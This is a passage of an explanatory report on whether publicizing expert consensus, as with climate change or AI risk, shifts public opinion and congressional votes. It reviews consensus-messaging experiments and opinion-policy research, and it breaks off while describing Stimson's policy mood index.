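# From Expert Consensus through Public Opinion to Votes in Congress: The Evidence and the Case of AI Risk

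## The route from experts to voters to legislators, step by step

An expert consensus is broad agreement among qualified specialists on a stated claim, for example that human activity is warming the climate. Few legislators can judge such claims for themselves, so expert agreement can influence the laws they pass. One way is through voters, who learn that the experts agree and come to want action, and whose representatives then vote accordingly. Climate campaigners have long relied on this theory in publicizing the figure that 97% of climate scientists agree humans are warming the climate. People who worry about advanced AI have circulated expert statements with a similar hope.

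Experts can also reach legislators directly, by testifying at committee hearings, advising governments or briefing congressional staff. This doesn't require voters to change their minds, but it also gives legislators no electoral reason to act.

The route through voters has four links:

1. Experts agree on the claim.
2. The public learns that they agree. Researchers call the share of experts whom a person believes to agree *perceived consensus*, and a short statement meant to correct that belief a *consensus message*.
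3. People want the government to act, and care about it. *Policy support* is how far a person favors action; *salience* is how much the issue matters to them next to everything else, above all when they choose a candidate.
4. Legislators vote differently from how they would otherwise have voted.

Expert agreement has an effect by this route only if the public underestimates it. If 90% of specialists accept a claim and most people already guess 90%, telling them the figure gives them no new information. Experts can also agree about a danger but disagree about the remedy, and legislators vote on remedies. Finally, public support for a law can have low salience. A voter who tells a pollster that she favors a law and then never thinks about it again gives her representative little reason to worry about voting against it.

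### What a roll-call vote records

The route ends in a roll-call vote, in which a legislature records each member's choice by name. Under the Constitution, one-fifth of a quorum can demand one, which in the Senate means at least 11 senators, according to the glossary entry *roll call vote*. In the House, the presiding officer puts most questions to a voice vote first, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006), Congress's research staff. Members call out "aye" or "no" together and nobody records their individual votes, so a member who wants them recorded has to ask.

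Unlike a voice vote, a roll call vote records how each member voted, so constituents can check what their representative did. The data nonprofit USAFacts stresses this purpose in its *Roll call vote definition*. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). Because the vote was recorded, Insurance Journal (2025) could name the one senator who voted against removing the moratorium, the Republican Thom Tillis.

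The House held its 332nd roll call of 2026 on December 1 (Office of the Clerk, U.S. House of Representatives, *Roll Call 332*, 2026), but many bills never get one. In mid-September 2026, Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. A day later, McDaniel (2026), in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*, reported that the House had gone home until after the November midterms. Public opinion can't affect how members vote on a bill that never comes to a vote, but it may influence which bills the leadership brings up. Researchers who count only roll calls will miss that influence.

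### Replacement and anticipation

Voters can change roll-call votes by replacing a member of Congress, or the member can change position to avoid being replaced. *Dynamic Representation* (Stimson, Mackuen and Erikson, 1995) describes both mechanisms. It calls the second "rational anticipation", in which policymakers judge how the public's current views will affect them later, mainly at the next election, and act on that now. The paper found that policy in the House, the Senate, the presidency and the Supreme Court changed after public opinion did, though the mix of mechanisms differed between institutions.

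Replacing members is a slow and imprecise way for public opinion to change votes on one issue. House members face voters every two years and senators every six, and each new member brings positions on many issues. Opinion on an issue can change who wins only if the candidates differ on it, enough voters know that they differ, and some of those voters care enough to switch. New members can also change roll calls on issues that had nothing to do with their victory. If a party wins because of inflation and its members then vote for an AI bill, opinion about AI didn't cause those votes.

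Anticipation can work faster, and without anyone losing a seat. But legislators must know what their voters want, which is far from guaranteed, and must expect voters to notice and remember. Anticipation is also hard to observe. If the threat of defeat works, the incumbent adapts and wins again, so election results alone can't show that there was a threat.

The best-known evidence that anticipation accounts for much of policy's response to opinion comes from the states. Caughey and Warshaw (2017), in *Policy Preferences and Policy Change*, studied eight decades of state policy and found that changes in party control explained only a fraction of that response. MIT News' *People power* describes this as "adaptation" (anticipation) rather than "selection" (replacement). But the finding doesn't fully separate the two, because a moderate Democrat who loses a primary to a more liberal one is replaced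 without a change in party control.

The AI moratorium vote illustrates anticipation but is weak evidence for it. Tillis, the only senator to vote the other way, had just announced that he wouldn't run again, and he said the decision gave him "pure freedom to call balls and strikes as I see fit", as the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. This is consistent with the other 99 voting with their voters in mind. But about a third of them had won six-year terms only eight months earlier, and they voted the same way as colleagues who faced an election the next year.

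### Responsiveness and congruence

Political scientists usually measure the connection between opinion and votes with a regression, a method for fitting a line through data:

Policy = a + b × Preferences + e

*Preferences* is the level of public support, in the country or in one district. *Policy* is whether a measure becomes law, or whether a member votes yes. The slope *b* is *responsiveness*, the rise in the chance of a policy or a yes vote for each extra point of support. The intercept *a* is a constant. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, explains that a positive intercept implies more policy than the public prefers and a negative one implies less. The term *e* covers everything else, such as party, donors, the member's own convictions and luck.

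*Congruence*, by contrast, means that the vote or policy matches what the majority wants. The term can mislead readers of the older literature. Enns traces this kind of analysis to Miller and Stokes, who in 1963 compared opinion in congressional districts with roll-call votes and called the relationship congruence. Most researchers would now call it responsiveness.

A made-up example shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose that 55% of voters in a district support a bill, and their representative has a 30% chance of voting yes. Support then rises to 65%, and the chance of a yes rises to 40%. The chance rose by one percentage point for each point of support, so *b* is 1 and *a* is −25 percentage points. The legislator is very responsive, yet was more likely to vote no than yes both times, even though a majority wanted the bill. If the same line held at higher levels of support, 75% of voters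 would have to support the bill before a yes became as likely as a no.

In a House of 435 such members, the expected number of yes votes rises from about 130 to 174. That is a very large shift by the standards of any campaign, but the bill still fails, because it needs 218 votes when everyone votes. *b* is the number that matters for estimating how many votes a change in opinion would move. Whether those votes change the outcome depends on *a* and on how close the bill was to begin with.

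A perfectly congruent legislator can also appear unresponsive. Such a legislator would vote yes at both 55% and 65% support, and a regression on those two points would give a slope of zero. Low responsiveness may therefore mean that the majority already has what it wants.

The first pattern, responsive but biased, appears in real policy. Simonovits, Guess and Nagler (2019), in *Responsiveness without Representation*, estimated what minimum wage people in each state wanted and compared it with the state's actual minimum wage. Because both figures are in dollars, they could measure how much the minimum wage rose with public preferences and how far apart the two were. States whose residents wanted higher minimum wages had higher ones, but in every state the legal minimum was below what the public wanted, on average by about two dollars. Matsusaka (2025) studied roll-call votes on laws that opponents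 had challenged by referendum and found that legislators voted with majority opinion 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips.

Most regressions of this kind compare different districts at one moment. Liberal districts elect liberal members, so the slope would be steep even if no sitting member had ever changed a vote because opinion changed. A consensus campaign needs to know what happens when opinion shifts within the same district, and that slope may be much flatter. Causation can also run backwards, when voters take their view of a bill from a *party cue*, a signal from their party's leaders about what to think. Studies that follow opinion and policy over time, such as the work by Stimson and colleagues, show which moved first, but they can't rule out that some outside event moved both.

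### How researchers measure each link

Researchers usually use survey experiments to measure what the public learns and what it wants. They randomly assign respondents to read either a consensus message or something neutral or nothing, then ask both groups the same questions. Because assignment is random, a difference between the groups larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the message. But the conditions make messages look more effective than they would be in everyday life, because respondents read a message they might have scrolled past at home, see no counterarguments, and often answer the questions within minutes.

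Field experiments keep the random assignment but measure real behavior in ordinary life. Researchers might mail letters to randomly chosen households and later check who voted, or send poll results to randomly chosen legislators and compare their roll-call votes with those of colleagues who got nothing. Samples of legislators are small because there are only so many of them, and effects shrink because many people never open the letter.

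To compare results across different questionnaires, researchers convert them to an effect size, often written *g*. This is the difference between the average answers of the treated and untreated groups, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. If the average estimate of the consensus is 70% among people who read a message and 60% among people who didn't, and the standard deviation is 20 points, *g* is 0.5. A common rule of thumb treats 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

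These numbers are easier to understand as shares of the public. If the public splits evenly on an issue and opinion follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.5 on policy support would raise the share in favor from 50% to about 69%, while an effect of 0.05 would raise it to 52%. Two points can matter in a close district, but an effect that small is very hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 at the usual threshold for statistical significance, a researcher needs roughly 6,300 people in each group, compared with about 63 for an effect of 0.5. A study of all 100 senators, 50 to a group, could reliably detect only effects of about 0.56 or more, so a null result from a small experiment on legislators is weak evidence that there was no effect.

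An effect of 0.5 on perceived consensus also does not imply a similar effect on policy support. People can revise their estimate of expert agreement after hearing the figure without changing their minds about what the government should do.

### Why the links multiply

What comes out of one link is what goes into the next, so the effects multiply. If each of three links passes on half of what it receives, an eighth comes out at the end. Here is a fuller version, with every value invented:

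| Step | Value | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in perceived consensus among people who see the message | 15 points | 15 points |
| Share of voters who see it | 40% | 6 points, averaged over all voters |
| Rise in policy support per point of perceived consensus | 0.2 points | 1.2 points of support |
| Rise in the chance of a yes vote per point of support | 0.5 points | 0.6 points of probability |
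| Members voting in the House | 435 | about 2.6 votes |

Doubling any of these values doubles the result, and setting any of them to zero makes it zero. The weak value is the 0.2, the step from knowing that experts agree to wanting a law, and better work elsewhere can't make up for it. Showing the message to every voter would yield a total of 6.5 votes. If everyone's estimate of expert agreement instead rose from 60% to 100%, that 40-point gain would raise support by 8 points and yield about 17 votes. A campaign could do better than that only by changing how belief in the consensus leads people to demand a law, or how legislators respond to that demand.

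Errors multiply too. If the 15, the 0.2 and the 0.5 might each be half or twice as large, the answer could be anywhere from a third of a vote to 21 votes, though the extremes would require all three to be wrong in the same direction, which is unlikely. This is a good reason to study the links one at a time. In the exchange that Ryan (2026) introduced in *A forum on representation and responsiveness in public policy*, Scudder and Grillos recommend measuring each step between the public and policy, instead of relying only on how well opinion and outcomes match.

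The arithmetic rests on two assumptions, and neither is safe. One is that the links are independent of each other, so that multiplying averages gives the right average. Suppose that half of voters raise their estimate of the consensus by 20 points when they see a message, but their views on policy never depend on what experts think. The other half would gain 0.4 points of support per point of perceived consensus, but they distrust the message and don't change their estimate. The averages are 10 points and 0.2, which multiply to 2 points of support, but the true effect is zero. If the same half were both persuaded by the message and inclined to follow experts, the true effect would be 4 points. A similar problem affects the link from voters to legislators. A campaign that makes people care more about an issue may also make legislators more responsive on it, and then the 0.5 in the table is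 too low.

The other assumption is that effects add up, so that a tenth point of support counts for as much as the first, a second message does as much as the first, and one point in each of ten districts is worth the same as ten points in one. Legislators probably don't work that way. A member whose voters favor a bill by 80% to 20% has little reason to care about another point in either direction, while a member in an evenly split district might care a lot. Small gains in a survey experiment also don't simply scale up to a national campaign, because a national campaign attracts opponents. Once opponents publicize their own experts, or a party's leaders come out against the bill, voters no longer hear only the message that was tested in the experiment.

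## What telling people about an expert consensus does to their beliefs

Researchers have tested the first half of this route, from expert agreement to public demand for action, mostly with survey experiments about climate change. The idea behind these experiments appeared in a 2002 memo in which the Republican strategist Frank Luntz advised the Bush White House to keep stressing scientific uncertainty about global warming, because voters would change their minds once they thought scientists had settled the question. The psychologist Sander van der Linden (2021), in *The Gateway Belief Model (GBM)*, recounts the memo and concludes that research has confirmed Luntz's intuition. The experiments show that a consensus message changes what people think scientists believe, but the evidence that it changes what people want done is much weaker.

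### The gateway belief model

Van der Linden and several colleagues developed a theory of how a consensus message works its way through a person's opinions, which they call the gateway belief model. It has three steps:

1. Someone reads that 97% of climate scientists agree, and raises their estimate of the consensus.
2. They then become more inclined to believe that climate change is happening and that humans cause it, and they worry about it more.
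3. Because of those beliefs and that worry, they want more done about it.

Perceived consensus is the "gateway" because the later changes depend on it. The theory predicts that effects shrink at each step, since the message is about what scientists think and doesn't mention policy. Van der Linden explains the second step by two rules of thumb people use when they can't judge a question themselves: trust experts, and assume that what most experts agree on is correct. Conservatives may also find it easier to accept that scientists hold a view than to adopt it themselves.

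The early evidence was correlational. People who think a larger share of scientists believe in climate change are also more likely to believe in it themselves, and a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) ranked perceived consensus third among the psychological predictors of that belief. But people who already believe in climate change may assume that scientists do too, which would produce the correlation even if telling people about the consensus did not change their beliefs.

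Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, tried to avoid this problem with an experiment on 1,104 Americans. Participants answered questions about climate change on scales from 0 to 100. Then 989 of them saw one of ten versions of the 97% message, while 115 controls read unrelated news, and everyone answered the same questions again. Estimates of the consensus rose by 12.8 points more in the message group than among the controls.

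To follow the effect further, the authors fitted a path model, a set of linked regressions with one coefficient for each arrow in the theory. These were the results:

| From | To | Points gained per one-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | Belief that climate change is happening | 0.12 |
| Perceived consensus | Belief that humans cause it | 0.15 |
| Perceived consensus | Worry | 0.07 |
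| Belief that it is happening | Worry | 0.07 |
| Belief that humans cause it | Worry | 0.13 |
| Belief that it is happening | Support for action | 0.08 |
| Belief that humans cause it | Support for action | 0.08 |
| Worry | Support for action | 0.19 |

Multiplying along each chain and adding the results gives the effect on support. A one-point rise in perceived consensus raises worry by about 0.10 points, 0.07 directly and 0.03 through the two beliefs. It raises support by about 0.04 points, which is the sum of 0.12 × 0.08 through the first belief, 0.15 × 0.08 through the second and 0.10 × 0.19 through worry. The message raised perceived consensus by 12.8 points, so under this model it raised support for action by about half a point out of 100.

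### Kahan's reanalysis and the authors' reply

In 2017 the Yale law professor Dan Kahan reanalyzed the original paper's public data in *The "Gateway Belief" illusion*. He pointed out that the original paper compared the message group with the controls only on perceived consensus. For the other questions it gave average changes for all participants combined, so readers couldn't tell how much of a change came from the message.

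Kahan made the missing comparisons between the message group and the controls. When participants answered for the second time, the two groups' average answers on belief, worry and support didn't differ significantly. Comparing how much each person had changed is a more sensitive test. On that test, the message group moved 3.9 points further than the controls on human causation and 2.8 points further on worry, both statistically significant differences. The differences on whether climate change is happening (2.5 points) and on support for action (2.1 points) were not statistically significant.

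Kahan's other main objection was to the path model, which included a direct effect of the message only on perceived consensus. The remaining coefficients measured how changes in people's answers were correlated across the whole sample, including the control group. Kahan argued that these were the same kind of correlations the experiment was meant to improve on.

Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, in *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?*, replied that a chain of effects can exist even when the overall effect on the last variable is too small to detect. They had also tried adding direct effects of the message on every other variable, but these were not statistically significant once the model included perceived consensus. They attributed the weak results to the small control group and reported other tests in which support did change. In one, 40% of the message group had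 a change in support above the median, compared with 21% of the controls.

Kahan was right that the experiment hadn't shown an effect on support, but it hadn't ruled one out either. The estimate of 2.1 points has a standard error of about 1.3, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 4.7. That range includes zero, the half-point effect that the path model implies, and an effect nine times as large. Kahan reports in a footnote that a method that allows for unequal variation in the two groups gives a standard error of 0.8, which would have made the estimate significant, and he explains why he preferred the conventional method.

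One of Kahan's criticisms also applies to much of the later research. Nearly a third of the people told that 97% of scientists agree then gave 97% as their own estimate, and some of them may only have been repeating the number. Van der Linden and colleagues answer that they hid the survey's purpose by including unrelated questions, and that in an experiment by Graham Dixon an irrelevant high number didn't raise estimates of the consensus. Dixon's result shows that people don't simply raise their estimates after seeing any high number, but it doesn't show that they believe the number they repeat.

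The other criticism is of how "support for action" was measured. Participants said whether "people should be doing more or less to reduce climate change", which could mean recycling as easily as a carbon tax. More than a quarter of both groups chose the maximum, so their scores could not rise. Tatyana Deryugina and Olga Shurchkov asked about specific policies, which is more relevant to a legislator deciding on a bill. They found that a consensus message made people more likely to think that humans cause climate change but no more supportive of those policies.

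### What larger experiments found

Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019), in *The Gateway Belief Model*, repeated the experiment with 6,301 Americans, half of whom saw the message. The researchers also asked about drunk-driving laws and the Apple Watch, and told participants that they had picked the message at random from a database of media statements. This time the message had a statistically significant effect on every outcome, including support for action. The effects shrank along the chain as the theory predicts, from 0.88 standard deviations on perceived consensus to 0.09 on support.

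Pooled evidence also shows a smaller effect on belief than on perceived consensus. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues, 2022), a preregistered meta-analysis, combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified (GM) food and vaccination. A single message raised perceived consensus by 0.55 standard deviations and belief in the scientific claim by 0.12. If the public were evenly split on a claim, an effect of 0.12 would raise the share of believers to about 55%.

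Most of the climate experiments took place in the United States, but Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, recruited 10,527 people on six continents. One group saw the usual 97% message, a second also read that 88% of experts call climate change a crisis, and a third served as a control. The usual message raised perceived consensus by 0.47 standard deviations and had small effects on belief and worry. The estimated effect on support for action was 0.02, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.08. The researchers calculated that the data were about 1.6 times as likely if the message had no effect on support as if it had a small positive one, which is weak evidence either way.

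Adding the 88% figure did not further increase worry, support or belief in a crisis. Participants already guessed that about 84% of experts would call climate change a crisis, so they learned little from the message. *Communicating consensus among climate scientists increases estimates of consensus*, by van Stekelenburg, Bleize and colleagues, reports a worldwide test in which telling people about the consensus also raised perceived consensus and belief in human-caused climate change.

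For each of the three climate experiments, the table shows the difference between people who saw the 97% message and people who didn't.

| Outcome | 2015, points out of 100 | 2019, points out of 100 | 2019, effect size | 27 countries, effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | 12.8 | 16.2 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Belief that humans cause it | 3.9 | 3.3 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
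| Worry | 2.8 | 1.7 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Support for action | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The 2019 figures measure support on a scale from 1 to 7. Support rose by 0.11 in the message group and by 0.03 in the control group. The difference of 0.08 is 1.3% of the scale's six-point range, so the message raised support by 1.3 points on a 100-point scale.

The published effect size of 0.09 can mislead because it is the effect divided by the standard deviation of the *changes* in people's answers. That is smaller than the standard deviation of the answers themselves, since few people change their minds much within one survey. Multiplying 0.09 by the standard deviation of people's answers on support, 1.55, gives 0.14, or 2.3 points out of 100, which overstates the effect. Compared with how widely people differ in their opinions, the effect is only about 0.05 standard deviations, or two percentage points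 in an evenly split public.

An effect of 0.05 also lies inside the interval from the 27-country experiment, so the two studies don't contradict each other. The samples differed too. Two-thirds of the participants in the 27 countries had a university degree. Before seeing any message, participants there estimated the consensus at about 85% on average, compared with 67% in the 2019 American sample, so there was less misperception for the message to correct.

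Dividing 1.3 points of support by 16.2 points of perceived consensus gives about 0.08, compared with 0.2 in the previous section's made-up example.

### Why a path model can find an effect that a simple comparison misses

Rode, Remshard and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model*, pooled nine studies with 12,975 participants in a single path model. They found that consensus messages increase belief, worry and support for public action. This analysis and the 27-country one estimate different quantities, so their results only seem to conflict.

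Landrum and Slater define the standard terms in *Open Questions in Scientific Consensus Messaging Research*. The *total effect* of a message is the whole change in support that seeing it causes. The *indirect effect* is the part that occurs through mediators, the variables between the message and support, which here are perceived consensus, beliefs and worry. The *direct effect* is the rest. In a linear model, the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

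A researcher can estimate the total effect by comparing the average answers of two randomly assigned groups. This requires few assumptions, but small effects are hard to detect. An indirect effect is the product of several coefficients, each estimated from differences among all the participants, and it can be far more precise. In the 2015 data, the total effect on support was 2.1 points with a standard error of 1.3, which is not statistically significant. The indirect effect was only 0.50 points, but it was highly significant because its standard error was 0.12.

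The experimenters randomly chose who saw the message, but they didn't control how far each person revised their estimate of the consensus. People who raised that estimate may have raised their other answers for unrelated reasons, such as being more agreeable or paying more attention the second time. In the 2019 replication, people who solved a word puzzle instead of reading the message still reported more worry at the end of the survey than at the start, by 0.18 on the seven-point scale. The message added only 0.10 to that. If people's answers to different questions drift upward together, some of the drift will appear in a path model as an effect of perceived consensus.

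The indirect effect in a path model can also leave out an opposing effect of the same message. For example, a message might raise support by one point through perceived consensus but lower it by one point because its tone annoys people. The indirect effect would then be positive and the total effect zero. Large direct effects of this kind are unlikely here, because the 2019 replication tested for them and found none that were significant.

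The nine studies also overlap heavily with evidence already described. They include the 2019 replication, whose 6,301 participants are close to half of the total. They can't also include the whole 27-country experiment, because its control group and 97% group alone have 7,000 participants, more than the number remaining. The path model therefore gives a lot of weight to one American experiment that had already found a small positive total effect.

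The total effect is what matters for votes in Congress, because it measures whether a campaign makes a legislator's voters want a law more. The evidence for a total effect is weak. Landrum and Slater write that researchers rarely, if ever, find total effects on attitudes or policy support, although the 2019 replication did find them. Većkalov and colleagues cite another meta-analysis, which covered many kinds of climate message and found no effect on support for action. Most of these results are consistent with a total effect of about one point on a general question about "doing more", measured minutes after a single exposure, and with no effect on support for specific policies.

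Van der Linden suggests that researchers could test the chain better by manipulating each step separately instead of inferring it from correlations between people's answers. He also notes that researchers have hardly tried consensus messages in real campaigns, such as door-to-door canvassing.

### GM food, vaccines and cannabis

In the meta-analysis of 43 experiments, messages about GM food worked about as well as messages about climate change. Van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues (2021) tried to improve on these messages in *Boosting Understanding and Identification of Scientific Consensus*. In three experiments with more than 1,500 Americans who held false beliefs, they taught participants why scientific consensus is worth attending to and how to recognize it, then gave them a news article that reported one. For GM food, the lesson and article together corrected more false beliefs than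 the article alone, but adding the lesson may not have helped with climate change. People who reject climate science may already know what a consensus is and distrust the scientists, but the experiments didn't test that explanation.

The meta-analysis included too few vaccine experiments to support a conclusion, and the individual results conflict. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* (van der Linden, Clarke and Maibach, 2015) found large effects. People who saw a message about doctors' agreement believed less in a link between vaccines and autism than people who didn't, and their support for vaccination was 0.44 standard deviations higher. But the control group had only 43 people, so the true effect could be much smaller.

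Unlike most others, this experiment also tested a message about agreement on a remedy. One version of the message said that 90% of medical scientists agree that vaccines are safe, while another said that 90% agree that all parents should have to vaccinate their children. The versions raised perceived consensus about equally and were merged in the published comparison, so it can't show whether agreement about the law increased support more than agreement about the facts did.

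*Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, a later vaccine experiment, surveyed people twice. People who perceived more agreement among scientists were more supportive of vaccination, but ten of the twelve effects of the consensus messages on belief, worry and policy support were statistically insignificant, including all four on policy support, which were close to zero. The two significant effects followed no consistent pattern. We would expect these results if people infer what scientists think from their own opinions, as well as the other way around.

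*Influences of study design on the effectiveness of consensus messaging* tests the gateway model on medical cannabis. The message changed people's estimates of how many scientists agree, but no other path in the model was statistically significant.

### The wording and the percentage

Messages seem to raise perceived consensus only when they give a number. Landrum and Slater describe an experiment by Teresa Myers and colleagues in which several ways of giving the figure, such as "97%" and "97 out of 100", raised perceived consensus, but saying that "an overwhelming majority" of climate scientists agreed did no better than no message. One reason may be that people think a consensus requires much less agreement than 97%. When Landrum and colleagues asked what share of scientists would have to agree for there to be a consensus, the average answer was 62%.

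The reported percentage of experts who agree also has to be high. Sedona Chinn and colleagues tested a range of percentages on subjects without political or religious overtones. People told that 25% or 45% of scientists agreed with a claim were less certain of it than people who got no message, while figures of 65%, 85% and 95% made no significant difference. Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen found that support for environmental policies fell when people learned of even modest disagreement, for example that 80% of scientists agreed instead of 98%. Publicizing an accurate figure could therefore reduce support for a law if the public had assumed that experts were nearly unanimous. Campaigners on AI would face that risk if specialists agreed less than the public thinks.

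### How long the effect lasts

Van der Linden's review found few experiments that followed people beyond a single survey. In one of them, about half of the message's effect was gone after a week. When Deryugina and Shurchkov surveyed their participants again after six months, the participants' belief that humans cause climate change was no longer significantly different from what it had been before the message.

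Nobody has established that the effect keeps halving every week. If it did, a 16-point gain in perceived consensus would shrink to one point after four weeks, and a message in June would have no measurable effect by a November election. But decay may slow after the first week, and some people may remember the figure indefinitely. A real campaign would also repeat the message, though researchers don't yet know how many repetitions it takes to keep people's estimates from falling back. Van der Linden mentions that Americans' perception of the consensus has risen since 2015. That is compatible with repetition working, but many other things about climate change were in the news over those years.

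### What opposing claims do

Logemann, Rode and colleagues (2025), in *The gateway (mis)belief model*, reanalyzed two experiments on a message disputing the expert consensus, a petition supposedly signed by more than 31,000 American scientists who rejected human-caused climate change. Fact-checkers had debunked the petition long before.

In the first experiment, 207 people saw the 97% message. A week later about half of them saw the petition. Those who saw it then put the consensus at 83%, compared with 90% for the rest, and were less sure that climate change was happening. Their support for action was slightly lower, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In the second experiment, 392 people saw only the petition and 363 solved a word puzzle instead. The petition lowered perceived consensus by about nine points and significantly reduced every other belief in the model. Support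 for action fell by 0.20 on a seven-point scale, equivalent to about 3.3 points on a 100-point scale.

That loss is two and a half times the gain from the consensus message in the 2019 replication. The comparison is rough because the samples differed, and the second experiment drew on an online workforce in which liberals outnumbered conservatives two to one. Logemann and colleagues suspect that misinformation may weaken established beliefs less than accurate messages strengthen them. The raw numbers on support for action point the other way.

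Lower perceived consensus also explained less than half of the fall in support. In the path model for the second experiment, the petition's direct effect on support was nearly twice as large as its indirect effect through perceived consensus (−0.09 against −0.05 in standardized units). If that is right, correcting people's estimate of the consensus afterward would restore only part of the lost support.

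Van der Linden's review cites other experiments in which misinformation, or messages that presented the science as politicized, cancelled the effect of a consensus message. Researchers have had some success with "inoculation", which means warning people in advance that they will meet misleading claims and explaining the tricks involved. Accurate counter-messages can also weaken a consensus message. If opponents of a bill can name real specialists who disagree, there is no false claim to debunk, and the work on disagreement among scientists suggests that a few such specialists will be enough to reduce support.

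### Political opponents and backfire

Kahan has long argued that people judge scientific evidence in ways that protect their standing in their political or cultural group. On that view, telling conservatives that climate scientists agree could make them distrust scientists more and widen the divide. Psychologists call an effect opposite to the one intended a *backfire*.

Consensus messages rarely backfire in these experiments. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022), in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, pooled 20 experiments with 19,200 participants and found no overall evidence of backfire. "Reactance" is the irritation people feel when they think someone is pushing them, and conservatives may feel it without moving away from the message. Landrum and Slater cite data in which Republicans and climate skeptics were more likely than others to call a consensus message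 manipulative.

Some studies have reported that consensus messages backfire among certain groups. John Cook and Stephan Lewandowsky found this among Americans with strong free-market views, but the effect didn't reappear when they repeated the test with Ullrich Ecker in a larger American sample. Kahan also cites a study by Toby Bolsen and James Druckman that reported backfire among politically sophisticated Republicans. Van der Linden and colleagues object that every partisan group in that study raised its estimate of the consensus.

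Conservatives tend to raise their estimates of the consensus more than liberals do. In the 2019 replication they started at 62%, compared with 76% for liberals, and gained more. In the 27-country experiment the message raised estimates more among people on the right and people who distrusted climate scientists, mainly because they had started lower. In the 2015 experiment the effect was 21.5 points larger for Republicans than for Democrats, but part of that gap came from the control group. According to Kahan's breakdown, Republicans who never saw the message lowered their estimates by about ten points between the two rounds of questions, which is hard to explain except by chance in a very small group.

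In the 2019 replication, conservatives' larger gains in perceived consensus did not come with reliably larger gains in belief, worry or support for action. The gateway model predicts only a small difference on those outcomes, so the result doesn't refute it. But the people who learn most from a consensus message may be the ones whose policy views depend least on what scientists think, in which case multiplying the average effects would overstate the total effect.

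## How changes in national opinion reach policy over time

If publicizing expert agreement raises public support for action, the next question is whether that support changes policy. The most direct evidence comes from studies that track opinion and policy over years or decades and check whether policy changes after opinion does. It usually does, though slowly, and more reliably after large shifts on issues people care about. These studies are a weaker guide to the effects of a small shift on one issue, which is what a consensus message produces.

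### Matching opinion changes with policy changes

Gilens (2012), in *Affluence and Influence*, illustrates the simplest method by asking whether spending on space exploration declines over a period when public support for that spending declines. Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, applied this method to every American policy question they could find that pollsters had repeated in the same words between 1935 and 1979. They kept the changes in opinion that were too large to be sampling error and checked which way policy had moved by a year after the later survey.

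They found 357 such changes in opinion. Policy moved in the same direction in 153 cases, moved in the opposite direction in 78 and did not change in 120. The other six were unclear.

People often summarize this result by saying that policy follows opinion two-thirds of the time, because policy moved in the same direction as opinion in 153 (66%) of the 231 cases in which it changed. Those 153 cases are 43% of all 357 opinion changes. Neither figure measures influence, since a policy that changed in a random direction would match opinion half the time. If some of the 231 policy changes followed opinion and the rest were random, 75 must have followed opinion to produce 153 matches. That is about one in five of all the opinion changes.

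That estimate is crude. Some of the 120 policies that didn't move may already have been where the public wanted them, and for others a shift in opinion may have prevented a change. Page and Shapiro's "congruence" also means only that policy moved in the same direction as opinion, not that it reached the level the public wanted.

Policy changes matched opinion changes more often when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient. Page and Shapiro also concluded that opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion, though they warned against inferring that American government is responsive in general.

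Large changes in opinion are rare. *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public* (Page and Shapiro 1988) examined an expanded collection of 1,128 repeated survey questions. On 58% of them, opinion never moved by as much as six percentage points, roughly the smallest change that sampling error couldn't easily explain. Of the 556 changes that were at least that large, 44% were smaller than ten points. Only 13% were around 20 points or more, and those usually came after many years of gradual movement. Sharp reversals within a few years were also uncommon, appearing in 31 of the 173 questions that pollsters had asked often enough to check.

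In the large 2019 experiment on climate change, one consensus message raised support for action by about 1.3 points out of 100. The two scales aren't identical, but Page and Shapiro would probably have classified this change as no change, given their six-point threshold. Their results therefore don't show how often policy follows shifts of that size.

Page and Shapiro's work is more encouraging about experts' influence on opinion. They took 80 policy questions that pollsters had repeated within weeks or months and coded the television news broadcast in between. Statements by commentators and supposedly nonpartisan experts were associated with very large changes in opinion. They give the example of the public tending to turn against SALT II, a proposed nuclear arms treaty with the Soviet Union, when arms-control experts say it would give the Soviets an advantage in missiles.

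These experts were giving views on what the government should do, whereas the 97% message states a fact. That difference may be one reason the message has less effect on policy support. But the television study had no random assignment. Experts often appear on the news because something has happened, and that event may change people's minds whatever the experts say.

### How Stimson and colleagues measured opinion and policy

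Studies that take issues one at a time face a mismatch between what voters think about and what legislators decide. In *Opinion and Policy*, Stimson, MacKuen and Erikson (1994) argue that policymaking is specific and detailed, while most citizens don't follow politics closely enough to have real opinions about the details. Citizens do have meaningful views on whether the government should do more or less about a problem. Legislators never vote directly on "more" or "less", but each detailed choice they make moves policy a little in one direction or the other.

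Stimson and colleagues measured opinion at the general level with *policy mood*, an index Stimson had developed. It combines many survey questions, on subjects such as health, education, welfare and regulation, into one yearly estimate of how much government the public wants.

The difficulty in building it is that pollsters ask different questions in different years. If 60% favored more school spending in one year and 45% favored stricter business regulation in another, the drop may only reflect the change of question. Stimson's method therefore compares each question only with itself:

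1. For each question and year, divide the liberal answers by the liberal and conservative answers combined, leaving out people in the middle.
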